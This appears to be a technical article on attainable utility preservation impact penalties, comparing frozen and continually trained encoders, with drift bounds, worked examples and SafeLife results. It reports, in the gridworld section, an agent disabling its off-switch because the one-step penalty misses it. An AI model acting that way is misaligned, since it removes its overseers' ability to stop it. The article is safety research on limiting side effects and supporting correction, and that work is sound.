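# Frozen and Continually Trained Encoders in Attainable-Utility Impact Penalties

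## Attainable-utility penalties and why they use an encoder

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent earns reward for a task, and the method subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In small test worlds, researchers have generated each auxiliary goal by assigning a random number to every situation the agent could be in. In larger worlds, they have taken the goals from an encoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers. The encoder has to be trained, and the choice of when to stop training it affects what the penalty measures.

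### The penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested the method on small grids in *Conservative Agency*. One of these grids, Options, contains an agent, a crate and a goal cell. A *state* is a full description of the grid at one moment, here the positions of the agent and the crate. In each state the agent takes an *action*, either a step in one of four directions or the *no-op*, written ∅, which does nothing. *Reward* is a number that the designers attach to what happens, here 1 for reaching the goal. A reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ times its value, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states, and training adjusts it to increase the total discounted reward.

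Discounting makes the shortest route to the goal the most rewarding, but that route pushes the crate into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer route leaves the crate free. The task reward doesn't depend on what happens to the crate, so an ordinary learner takes the shortest route.

The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the discounted reward obtainable by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Any reward function has Q-values, including one that the agent never receives. An *auxiliary reward* is a reward function of this sort, which serves only to measure impact. With n auxiliary rewards, whose Q-values are Q₁ to Qₙ, AUP trains the policy on

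R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

The average of the absolute differences is the AUP penalty, and λ is the penalty weight.

As an invented example, suppose one auxiliary reward is 1 on every step the crate spends on a certain cell, γ is 0.996, and the agent could get the crate there in three steps. If the agent waits one step first, the reward starts after four steps, and the discounted total is 0.996⁴/(1 − 0.996), or about 246. If it steps aside and has to come back, the total is about 245. If it wedges the crate in the corner, the total is 0. Compared with waiting, the sidestep therefore changes this auxiliary Q-value by about 1, and the irreversible push changes it by about 246.

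The contrast holds generally. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a bound for any two states that an agent can travel between in both directions. If the longer journey takes k steps, the optimal value for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). When each journey takes one step, the bound is 1. If the agent cannot return, the difference can approach 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 in the example.

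The absolute-value bars in the formula mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal than if it had waited and been shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would leave that action unpenalised.

The comparison with the no-op is more contestable. It works where an idle agent does no harm, but Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) pointed out in *SafeLife 1.0* that for an agent driving a car, letting go of the wheel may be the least disruptive act when measured against doing nothing for the next instant. Turner acknowledged on the podcast AXRP (2021) that impact measures will have a lot of trouble where an agent has to make irreversible choices quickly.

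### Why arbitrary goals might protect the intended one

The designers' real goal need not be among the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues argued this using the example of a factory robot with a badly written reward. If the robot goes to the wrong place, little harm is done and the designers can correct the reward, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The damage also reduces the robot's ability to make every other product the machine could make. Because big irreversible changes interfere with many goals at once, an agent that keeps its ability to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the one the designers failed to write down.

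This claim assumes that goals are correlated, and the early support for it was mostly empirical. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the Options grid. If goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number to find one that resembled the true objective. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 there was no formal account of why it worked, only intuitions, such as that a dead agent can't do either of two things. The argument is also weaker for effects far from the agent. In the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner expected trouble with these because they may never show up in the agent's own auxiliary Q-values.

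### The gridworld version

In the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary reward assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, fixed for the whole trial. The default was thirty auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues also scaled the penalty differently, dividing the summed differences by the total of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing so that the size of the random numbers would not matter. This scaling makes λ easy to interpret. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can get no auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. The default λ was 0.67.

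The agent kept its Q-values in a table and learned them all at the same time. After each step from state s to state s′, it applied the same update for each auxiliary reward and for the penalised task reward, moving the Q-value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest current Q-value at s′. The agent moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the remaining 2,000, it usually took the action it currently estimated to be best under the penalised reward, and otherwise moved at random. The auxiliary Q-values used to compute the penalty were therefore still changing while the policy was learning from it. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, kept the same algorithm and settings.

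AUP has used changing Q-values from the start, well before anyone took the goals from a network that could itself change. In the gridworlds, these changes were harmless in the long run because the Q-values converge. For a finite world and a fixed reward, standard results guarantee that Q-learning (the table-updating method just described) converges if the agent keeps trying everything and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The auxiliary Q-values therefore converge first, followed by the penalty, the penalised reward, and finally the Q-values that define the policy. If the auxiliary reward keeps changing, the auxiliary Q-values have no fixed limit to approach, and the later steps of the proof no longer follow.

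This simple version of AUP produced the best outcome in four of the five test grids, compared with two for a standard learner. It failed in the grid where the agent can disable its off-switch, because the formula covers only one step ahead. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the difference is only 1. All five grids were solved by a variant that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid and compared acting once and then idling with idling throughout. This variant used auxiliary Q-values that the simpler agent had already finished learning, so its penalty function stayed fixed.

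### From single states to latent features

The gridworlds have dozens of states, while SafeLife, an environment Wainwright and Eckersley built to test side effects, has billions. Its board follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or clearing certain patterns, but the board also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward.

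Random numbers assigned to individual states are useless as goals on such a board. Each number is drawn independently, so the reward in one state carries no information about the reward in another, even if the two boards differ in only a single cell. An agent could find the best state only by visiting it, and it might be any of millions. A table needs repeated visits to each entry, but on boards with random elements nearly every state the agent meets is new. A neural network handles new states by treating similar inputs alike, which doesn't help when similar states have unrelated rewards. Turner and colleagues concluded that learning the Q-values of such rewards in SafeLife would take an extreme amount of experience.

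Designers can instead choose auxiliary goals by hand. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) allows for this in a scheme meant to keep agents open to correction. Its penalty is the average amount by which an action shifts the expected values of several auxiliary utilities, given the agent's beliefs about a state it cannot fully see. One suggested utility is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it does not. Choosing goals by hand suits a designer who knows what needs protecting, but SafeLife is meant to test agents that haven't been told which side effects count.

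Turner and colleagues used an encoder E, which maps an observation s to a short list of numbers, its latent features. They drew a list w of random weights between 0 and 1, one for each feature, and defined the auxiliary reward as the weighted sum w·E(s). With only one latent feature, the encoder's output served as the reward directly. The goal is still arbitrary with respect to the task, but observations with similar features now earn similar rewards, so a network that has learned the Q-values of some states has a basis for estimating those of others.

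Their encoder was half of a variational autoencoder, a design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder squeezes an input x into a short code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Since the code is much smaller than the input, the pair cannot simply copy, and training pushes it to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the inputs it sees. In the variational version the encoder outputs a range of plausible codes (a mean and a spread for each feature), and the decoder works from a random draw from that range. Training maximises

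E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the E stands for an average over those draws. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the input well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q lies from a fixed reference distribution p, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and so keeps the codes from scattering. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) adds that this makes the space of codes more even, which helps with inputs that the networks have not met. Side effects appear nowhere in the objective. A feature earns its place by helping to redraw the training images, and whether it also responds to damage is a matter of luck and of what the images contain.

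The SafeLife version drops the gridworld scaling and uses the plain average in the formula above, so the penalty depends on the scale of the encoder's output. Doubling that output would double the penalty unless the designers halved λ.

### The chain and the four ways of training it

With an encoder in place, each quantity rests on the one before it:

encoder E → auxiliary reward w·E(s) → auxiliary Q-values → AUP penalty → policy

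A change early in the chain affects the later steps, but not all at once. The auxiliary reward changes as soon as the encoder does, because computing it takes a single pass through the network. The auxiliary Q-values are estimated from experience, so they change only with further training. The policy determines which states the agent visits, so if the encoder trains on those observations, the policy also affects the encoder.

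Methods for training an AUP encoder differ in which parts keep changing while the policy learns, but the weights w stay fixed in all of them.

| Regime | Encoder and auxiliary reward | Auxiliary Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training with a frozen encoder | Fixed before the Q-values start to learn | Fixed before the policy starts to learn |
| Periodic refitting | Fixed between refits, different after each | Out of date after each refit until they relearn |
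| Co-trained encoder | Change throughout | Follow a reward that keeps changing |
| Random encoder, never trained | Fixed from the first step | Fixed before the policy starts to learn |

Turner and colleagues ran staged training in SafeLife, where it reduced side effects. They also tried a random encoder, which took a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image of the board.

The choice between frozen and continually trained encoders arose before it was applied to impact penalties. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared four kinds of features for agents rewarded for their own error in predicting the features of the next observation. The researchers wanted features that were compact, kept the important information and stayed stable over time, but none of the four kinds was guaranteed to have all three properties. Features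 from a random, untrained network are stable but may lose important information. Those from a variational autoencoder are compact and keep most of the important information, but they change for as long as the autoencoder trains. Training it beforehand would keep the features stable, but the obvious way to collect images for that is to act at random, and an agent acting at random mostly sees the area around its starting point.

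An option between staged training and co-training is to keep the encoder frozen while the auxiliary Q-values and the policy learn together. The gridworld agent learned this way, with random lists in place of an encoder. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues left joint training of the auxiliary networks and the policy to future work. They suggested off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from actions that another policy chose, partly because training the auxiliary networks separately may require substantial resources.

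## How a change in the encoder reaches the penalty

In an AUP agent, the latent features define the auxiliary reward w·E(s), and a neural network, the Q-network, can also take them as input to estimate the auxiliary Q-values. An update to the encoder can therefore change the penalty gradually, through the reward, and immediately, through the Q-network's input.

### The reward route and the input route

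On the *reward route*, the update changes the auxiliary reward of each state, and with it the auxiliary goal. Until the agent relearns the Q-values, they are *stale*, meaning that they still reflect an earlier version of the auxiliary reward.

The *input route* exists only if the Q-network reads latent features instead of raw observations. Many agents are built this way. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes the typical structure as a shared network that produces features, with a smaller "head" on top that turns them into Q-values. When the encoder changes, the head receives different numbers for the same observation, so its output changes immediately, before the head learns anything new. The new output may not be right for any goal, old or new, because the head learned from features that meant something else.

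Which routes are open depends on what the Q-network reads and whether it is still learning.

| | Q-network reads raw observations | Q-network reads latent features |
|---|---|---|
| **Q-network fixed** | Penalty unaffected | Input route |
| **Q-network still learning** | Reward route | Both routes |

The SafeLife agent belongs in the top left cell. Turner and colleagues trained each auxiliary Q-network for a million steps and then froze it. They trained the auxiliary rewards on shrunken images of the screen and everything else on the game's internal state, so by their description no Q-network took latent features as input. After the Q-networks were frozen, training the encoder further or even deleting it would not have changed the penalty.

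On the input route, the size of the disturbance depends on how sensitive the network is to its input. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, moving the features by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) applied this bound to a network that computes an extra reward for a language model. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of that reward was 0.002 with features from a frozen model and 0.087 with features from the model being trained.

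A designer can also close the input route for short periods by having the Q-network read features from a stored copy of the encoder. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TD7, an agent for simulated robots that uses such a copy while it continues to train its encoder. Every 250 steps, TD7 replaces the copy with a newer one and updates the reference Q-network used for learning targets. Without stored copies, the average score on one of five tasks fell from 3,361 to 2,262, while scores on the other four changed little.

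TD7 also stops errors in the Q-values from changing the encoder, and *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) adopted the same separation. This removes one cause of encoder drift, but the features still change because the encoder keeps learning from its own objective.

### How large the effect can be

Suppose an update changes the auxiliary reward by at most ε in any state. The correct auxiliary Q-values satisfy

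Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ · (average over next states s′ of maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′))

Let D be the largest change in any correct Q-value. The first term changes by at most ε. The second changes by at most γD, because the maximum of several numbers cannot move further than the number that moves most. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ ε/(1−γ)

*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves this for worlds with finitely many states, and *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a short argument for a wider class of worlds.

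The penalty is the difference between two Q-values, which may move in opposite directions, so it changes by at most 2ε/(1−γ). This bound is about 67ε at γ = 0.97, the SafeLife setting, and averaging over several auxiliary rewards does not change it. If each of Z features moves by at most δ and the weights lie between 0 and 1, ε can be as large as Zδ.

A penalty comes close to this limit only when the action commits the agent to a region where the auxiliary reward has risen by ε, waiting leaves it in a region where the reward has fallen by ε, and the agent cannot move between the two. Where the agent can easily undo the action, the earlier bound on journeys between two states still keeps the penalty small relative to the range of the auxiliary reward. Encoder drift therefore distorts the penalties on irreversible actions most, and these are the penalties whose accuracy matters most for AUP.

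That covers a single change followed by complete relearning. To see what happens when the encoder keeps changing, we can use *value iteration*, which repeatedly recalculates every Q-value from the equation above, using the previous values on the right-hand side. Each pass is called a sweep. With a fixed reward, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so at γ = 0.97, value iteration reduces the largest error by 90% in at most 76 sweeps.

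Now let the reward change by up to ε after every sweep. The sweep shrinks the old error to at most γ times its size, and then the correct values move by up to ε/(1−γ). If eₜ is the largest error after t rounds,

eₜ₊₁ ≤ γeₜ + ε/(1−γ)

Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, derives this inequality for any drifting update of this kind. The error settles at no more than ε/(1−γ)², which is about 1,100ε at γ = 0.97, and the error in the penalty can be up to twice that.

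These figures are worst cases derived from the definitions, and nobody measured them in an AUP agent. To reach 1,100ε, the reward would have to move in the same direction sweep after sweep. A variational autoencoder could not sustain this, because its training objective holds the features near a fixed distribution. If the agent is in a state it can never leave, and the reward there goes up or down by ε at random after each sweep, the errors partly cancel. Their typical (root-mean-square) size is then ε/((1−γ)√(1−γ²)), or about 137ε. This may be closer to what happens in practice, since Chu cites earlier work in which features drifted under gradient training much like a random walk. Slower updates also reduce the error, and with 100 sweeps between changes, the worst case falls to about 35ε.

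The problem is also worse in real training than the calculation suggests, because value iteration updates every state exactly, whereas an agent learns from a noisy sample of its own experience. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) analyses how accurately a learner can follow a moving target from noisy observations, which depends on the drift, the noise and the learning rate. Raising the learning rate reduces the lag behind the target but makes the estimate noisier.

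Csáji and Monostori proved a looser guarantee for Q-learning with a shrinking learning rate. If the reward eventually stays within δ of some fixed reward, the estimates eventually stay within 4δ/(1−γ)² of the correct Q-values for that reward. At γ = 0.97 this is about 4,400δ. The bound is too loose to be useful for an encoder whose features move far from any fixed version.

ε is also hard to measure because it is the largest change in any state, including states the agent has never visited. An engineer who compares old and new features on the agent's recent observations may find almost no drift even if the features of broken objects have changed a great deal, because a careful agent seldom sees broken objects. The Q-value of breaking something depends on those features.

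### Which changes are harmless

Some changes to the auxiliary reward do not affect the penalty. Suppose an encoder update adds the same constant c to the reward in every state of a task that never ends. Every course of action then earns an extra c on every step, so every correct Q-value rises by c/(1−γ) and the differences between Q-values stay the same. They stay the same even while the Q-values are stale, because each sweep raises all of them equally. This happens because adding a constant to every value on the right-hand side of the Q-value update adds γ times that constant to every result. Zhang proves this property for a fixed policy, and it also holds when the agent picks the best action.

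The constant no longer cancels where an action can end the episode. Fujimoto and colleagues follow the usual convention and set γ to 0 for a step that ends an episode, so later rewards don't count. With γ = 0.9 on other steps and an auxiliary reward of 0 everywhere, finishing carries no penalty. If the encoder drifts and the reward becomes 0.1 everywhere, finishing earns 0.1 while waiting forever earns 1, so the penalty for finishing rises to 0.9.

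If the reward becomes −0.1 instead, the best plan after waiting is to finish on the next step. This gives a total of −0.19, compared with −0.1 for finishing immediately, so the penalty is 0.09. The penalty for completing the task can therefore be ten times as large after an upward drift as after a downward drift of the same size.

SafeLife episodes can end this way, when the agent enters a goal cell. On one task, episodes averaged about 780 steps with AUP and 472 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. But the offset of the auxiliary reward may not have caused this difference. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent without an auxiliary reward, using a simple penalty for differing from the starting board, and its episodes were about as long as AUP's.

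Multiplying the features by a positive factor affects the penalty like a change in λ, although the auxiliary goal still ranks courses of action in the same order. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. An encoder whose output grew enough would have the same effect even if λ stayed the same.

Reversing a feature changes the goal, since the states that had the highest reward now have the lowest. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the correct Q-value for a reversed reward is minus the lowest total the agent could have obtained under the original reward. An agent trained to maximize the original reward has never estimated that total, so flipping the signs of its old Q-values does not give the new ones.

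Blending features causes a similar problem. The same paper proves that the Q-value of a weighted sum of rewards (with no negative weights) is at most the weighted sum of their separate Q-values. It can be less because one policy has to serve all the rewards. Suppose an agent at a fork can collect a prize worth 1 on either path but cannot go back for the other. The separate values add up to 2, but the combined value is 1 because the agent can collect only one prize. When features mix, the agent therefore has to relearn its Q-values, because designers can't recombine a stored set for each feature.

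Training a variational autoencoder discourages some of these changes but not others. Its objective pulls the features towards a bell curve with a fixed centre and spread, which limits offsets and rescaling. But because the bell curve is symmetric, an encoder that outputs −z, paired with a decoder that expects −z, scores exactly as well as the original pair. Swapping two features in both the encoder and the decoder also leaves the score unchanged, but it changes the auxiliary reward whenever that reward gives the two features different weights.

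A single feature is less likely to reverse its sign through small updates than when a designer retrains the encoder from new random parameters. Small updates would have to take the feature through a point where it gave the decoder no information, which would raise the training loss, whereas retraining can give the feature either sign. Gradual reversal is easier with several features, because the encoder can rotate one feature into another while keeping most of the information.

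### A reversed feature, sweep by sweep

An invented example shows how a reversal affects the penalty. A room contains one object, and the encoder has a single feature, which is +0.2 when the object is intact and −0.2 when it is broken. The auxiliary reward is the feature's current value, γ is 0.9, and breaking the object is permanent.

An agent that leaves the object intact earns 0.2 on every step, or 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 in total. Once the object is broken, the total from then on is −2. An agent that breaks it now earns 0.2 for the current step and then 0.9 × (−2), for a total of −1.6. The penalty for breaking the object is the difference between 2 and −1.6, or 3.6.

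When the encoder reverses, an intact object earns −0.2 and a broken one +0.2, so the auxiliary goal favours breaking the object. Breaking it now is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6. Waiting is worth almost as much, −0.2 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.24, because the agent can still break the object on the next step. The correct penalty is now 0.36, a tenth of what it was before the reversal. The same weakness of the one-step comparison let the simple gridworld agent disable its off-switch.

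When the encoder changes, the Q-values take time to move from their old values to the new ones. The table shows them during value iteration, assuming that the Q-network reads raw observations, so that the encoder affects them only through the reward.

| Sweeps since the reversal | Q-value of waiting | Q-value of breaking | Penalty for breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.60 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 1.60 | −2.00 | 3.60 |
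| 2 | 1.24 | −1.64 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | −1.32 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −1.02 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.36 | −0.76 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.13 | −0.53 | 0.65 |
| 7 | −0.09 | −0.31 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| 9 | −0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Eventually | 1.24 | 1.60 | 0.36 |

While the Q-values adjust, the penalty for breaking the object becomes very small. At sweep 8 it is less than half the new correct value and under a twentieth of the old one. The penalty dips because waiting was the better action for the old goal and breaking is better for the new one, so the gap between their Q-values has to close before it can open in the other direction. With a small learning rate the gap would close gradually, and at some point the penalty would be practically zero.

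From sweep 9 onwards the penalty is correct, although both Q-values are still about 1.55 too low. The two errors are equal, so they cancel when one Q-value is subtracted from the other. Anyone monitoring such an agent therefore can't infer a wrong penalty from large Q-value errors, or settled Q-values from a correct penalty.

Stale estimates also don't have to lie between the old answer and the new one. Csáji and Monostori constructed a process whose target alternates between 1 and −1, but whose estimates swing between about −19 and 19. Their update rule is designed to overshoot, but ordinary value iteration can behave in a similar way. Suppose an agent can only move back and forth between two cells, one of which earns 1 and the other 0, and the encoder swaps the two rewards after every sweep. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are always about 5.3 for the cell that currently earns 1 and 4.7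 for the other, but each cell's estimate eventually alternates between about 0 and 10.

The table also assumes that every sweep updates every Q-value. A Q-learning agent like the one in the gridworlds updates only the Q-value of the action it has just taken. Suppose it leaves the object alone throughout and each update completely replaces the old estimate. The Q-value of breaking then stays at −1.6, while the Q-value of waiting falls from 2 and settles at −1.64 after 23 updates. The penalty for breaking is then 0.04, and it stays there until the agent breaks something and corrects the estimate. The gridworld agent took occasional random actions throughout training, which keep estimates from staying out of date indefinitely, but in this room the random action that updates the estimate also destroys the object.

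If the Q-network reads the latent feature, the disturbance is sharper. The network has learned to output 2 for waiting and −1.6 for breaking when the feature is +0.2, and −2 for both actions when it is −0.2. After the reversal, the intact object produces −0.2, so the penalty for breaking it immediately drops from 3.6 to 0. The broken object produces +0.2, so the agent incurs a penalty of 3.6 for hitting the pieces. A fixed network would keep producing both errors for as long as the encoder stayed reversed.

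If the network keeps learning, the penalty for breaking the intact object rises from 0 to 3.6 after one sweep, then falls to the correct 0.36 after two. Recovery is faster here than on the reward route alone because the network's old outputs happen to suit the reversed feature. The network already assigns the correct value, 2, to waiting beside an object whose feature is +0.2. If the encoder had changed less symmetrically, the old outputs would not speed up recovery in this way.

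A designer who notices a reversal can flip the feature back before using it. Without that correction, relearning removes the staleness but leaves the agent with the new goal and its penalty of 0.36.

### Why the policy's own reward keeps moving

The penalty is part of the policy's reward, so if the auxiliary Q-values change from one day's training to the next, the same action in the same state gets a different reward, even though the task and the room have not changed.

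Suppose the agent in the example could gain 0.1 in discounted task reward by taking a shortcut straight through the object. With λ = 0.1, the shortcut is better whenever the penalty is below 1. Before the reversal the penalty was 3.6, so the best policy was to go around. In the table, the penalty falls from 1.12 at sweep 5 to 0.65 at sweep 6, so the best policy switches to breaking the object. It doesn't switch back, because the correct new penalty of 0.36 is also below 1. Xu proves more generally that the correct Q-values change smoothly with the reward, but the best policy can change abruptly when two actions are nearly tied.

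By the earlier bound, a change of ε in the auxiliary reward changes the correct penalty by up to 2ε/(1−γ), and so the policy's reward by up to 2λε/(1−γ). Applying the bound again to the policy's own Q-values gives a change of up to 2λε/(1−γ)², or about 220ε with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.97. The policy then has to learn these new values, so it lags behind the auxiliary Q-values, which themselves lag behind the encoder.

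Learning targets also move in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its estimates partly from its own later estimates. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* describes how both the data and the learning targets shift during training. The task reward usually stays fixed and gives the learning process a stable reference, but a drifting penalty removes that stability.

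Designers sometimes change the policy's reward on purpose. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learned the task first and then had time to adapt to the penalty. They controlled the pace and direction of that change, which scaled every penalty equally. Designers don't choose when encoder drift happens, and it can raise the penalty on one action while lowering it on another.

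The policy's response can then cause further drift. If a low penalty leads the agent to break more objects, a co-trained encoder receives more images of broken objects, and its features change again.

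## Staged training with a frozen encoder in SafeLife

Staged training prevents this feedback by finishing each part of the chain before training the next. In 2020, Turner and colleagues used it to train the first AUP agent with an encoder on four SafeLife tasks. On all four, the agent caused fewer side effects than one trained on the task reward alone, although the size of the reduction varied widely.

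### SafeLife and its side-effect score

On a SafeLife board, an empty cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. A two-by-two block is stable because each cell has three living neighbours. If the agent removes one cell and walks away, the cell grows back because the empty corner has three living neighbours. If the agent removes two, the remaining cells die because each has only one living neighbour.

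On each step the agent can move, create or destroy an adjacent cell, or do nothing. Cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking past. Under Wainwright and Eckersley's scoring, the agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal tile, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. It loses the points for a cell if that change is later undone. Green cells carry no points.

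The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing for the same number of steps. It is the lowest total needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where moving a cell d squares counts as tanh(d/5) (about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five) and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores 0. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4, as much as losing a two-by-two block.

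Wainwright and Eckersley average both arrangements over 1,000 more steps because a board with random elements develops differently each time. The extra steps also give the board time to settle. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that changes on a moving board can amplify an effect long after the episode ends.

The score is for testing only. An agent penalized for disturbing green cells would learn to avoid the specific damage the test measures, and its score would no longer show whether it avoids side effects that nobody has listed.

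### The three stages

In the first stage, the agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, divided equally among the eight levels it will later train on. The researchers shrink the screens it sees, convert them to grayscale and use them to train a variational autoencoder with only one latent feature, so the decoder reconstructs each screen from a single number. The encoder stays frozen after this stage.

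Freezing the encoder gives the auxiliary Q-values a fixed target. This sets ε to 0 in the earlier bounds, so nothing the Q-network learns goes out of date.

The second stage trains the Q-network for 1 million steps. Turner and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through many small changes, and modified it to estimate a Q-value for each action. During this stage the agent pursues the auxiliary goal, trying to reach states where the encoder's output is high. The resulting estimates replace the optimal auxiliary Q-values in the definition of AUP.

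In the third stage, a new PPO agent learns the task for 3.9 million steps while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1. On each step, the frozen Q-network supplies the two Q-values that the penalty compares.

Freezing the Q-network fixes the AUP penalty for every action in every state, so the penalty's weighted value changes only with the planned rise in λ. The agent also can't lower a penalty by influencing what the encoder or the Q-network learns, because both are frozen.

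Any errors in the Q-network also stay fixed, so further policy training cannot remove them. Suppose an action is harmless, so that its true auxiliary Q-value equals that of the no-op, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average absolute difference is then 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the agent receives a penalty for a harmless action. The penalty for the no-op is 0, because the formula subtracts its Q-value from itself, so estimation errors bias the agent towards inaction.

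These errors also make the evidence on larger encoders harder to interpret. In most settings, agents caused more side effects when the encoder had more latent features, but Turner and colleagues also found the resulting auxiliary rewards harder to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed out that the effect of more features therefore can't be separated from the effect of worse Q-values.

### A discrepancy in the published algorithm

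The published pseudocode does not match this description. The encoder is trained first in both, but the pseudocode then puts auxiliary training and policy training inside an outer loop, so the agent would resume training the auxiliary Q-values after each period of policy training. The encoder would stay frozen and the auxiliary goal would stay the same, but the penalty would change whenever the Q-network learned more.

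The loop can't be correct as printed. If its two inner parts last 1 million and 3.9 million steps, the outer loop repeats them 4.9 million times, for a total of about 24 trillion steps. Another line adds the task reward to the AUP reward, which already includes it.

According to the paper's text, the Q-network is fixed while the policy trains, and the researchers told their reviewers the same. Turner and colleagues later described the three stages as a single sequence in a blog post. Turner's thesis repeats both the statement in the text and the pseudocode loop that contradicts it. The loop is therefore probably a mistake.

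### Results on the four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone. Both methods had the same total number of steps, including AUP's preparatory stages. In the three "append" tasks the agent builds grey cells on blue tiles, and in the "prune" task it removes red cells. Append-still has more green cells than append-still-easy. Append-spawn adds spawners, which keep producing yellow living cells at random.

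| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 11% higher |

The figures are from the end of training, which lasted 5 million steps on every task except append-still, where all the agents trained for 6 million. The researchers tuned the settings on append-still-easy, the task with the best result, and used them unchanged on the other three tasks.

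The 27.8% figure is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on append-still-easy, AUP with its default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO and earned 98% as much reward. Part of the difference may come from the levels. Each task used four randomly generated sets of eight levels, with 18 runs in total, and performance varied considerably between the sets. A reviewer of the submitted version noted large overlaps between the methods in several of the main results.

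The researchers tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on, so the results show that AUP can learn to limit damage on those levels, which is easier than doing so on new ones. In separate runs, side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels. *SARL* reports scores on levels its agents had not trained on, but its method isn't directly comparable to AUP because it trains a separate safety agent with SafeLife's own side-effect information, which AUP never receives.

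The simple penalty for differing from the starting board led to fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, though the agent also earned less reward. In three of the four tasks, the board changes only when the agent acts, so the difference from the starting board is close to what the side-effect score measures. On append-spawn, where the board changes by itself, the simple penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward.

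The append-spawn results are therefore the strongest evidence for AUP. The AUP agent earned more reward than PPO, disturbed less than half as many green cells and took 67% as long to finish. It is still unclear why it did so much better there than on the apparently easier prune-still-easy, and Turner's blog post lists this as an open question.

The append-spawn agents followed a special schedule. PPO trained for 2 million steps on append-still-easy and then 3 million on append-spawn. AUP first trained its encoder and Q-network on both tasks for 1.1 million steps. It then trained its policy for 2 million steps on append-still-easy and 1.9 million on append-spawn, for the same total of 5 million steps.

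Including both tasks in the preparation mattered because the policy moved to a different kind of board halfway through training, when the encoder and the Q-network were already frozen. If these networks had been trained only on append-still-easy, they would have had no training on spawners and could not have learned from them later. The researchers could include both tasks because they knew in advance which environments the agent would enter. The result shows that a frozen encoder can cope with a planned change of environment, but an unplanned change would be a harder test.

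### An encoder that never learns

Turner and colleagues also tried a random encoder, which avoids drift because it is never trained. They called this condition AUP_proj (short for "projection") and drew the pixel weights between 0 and 1. With no autoencoder to train, the agent spends 1 million steps learning the auxiliary Q-values and the remaining 4 million learning the policy.

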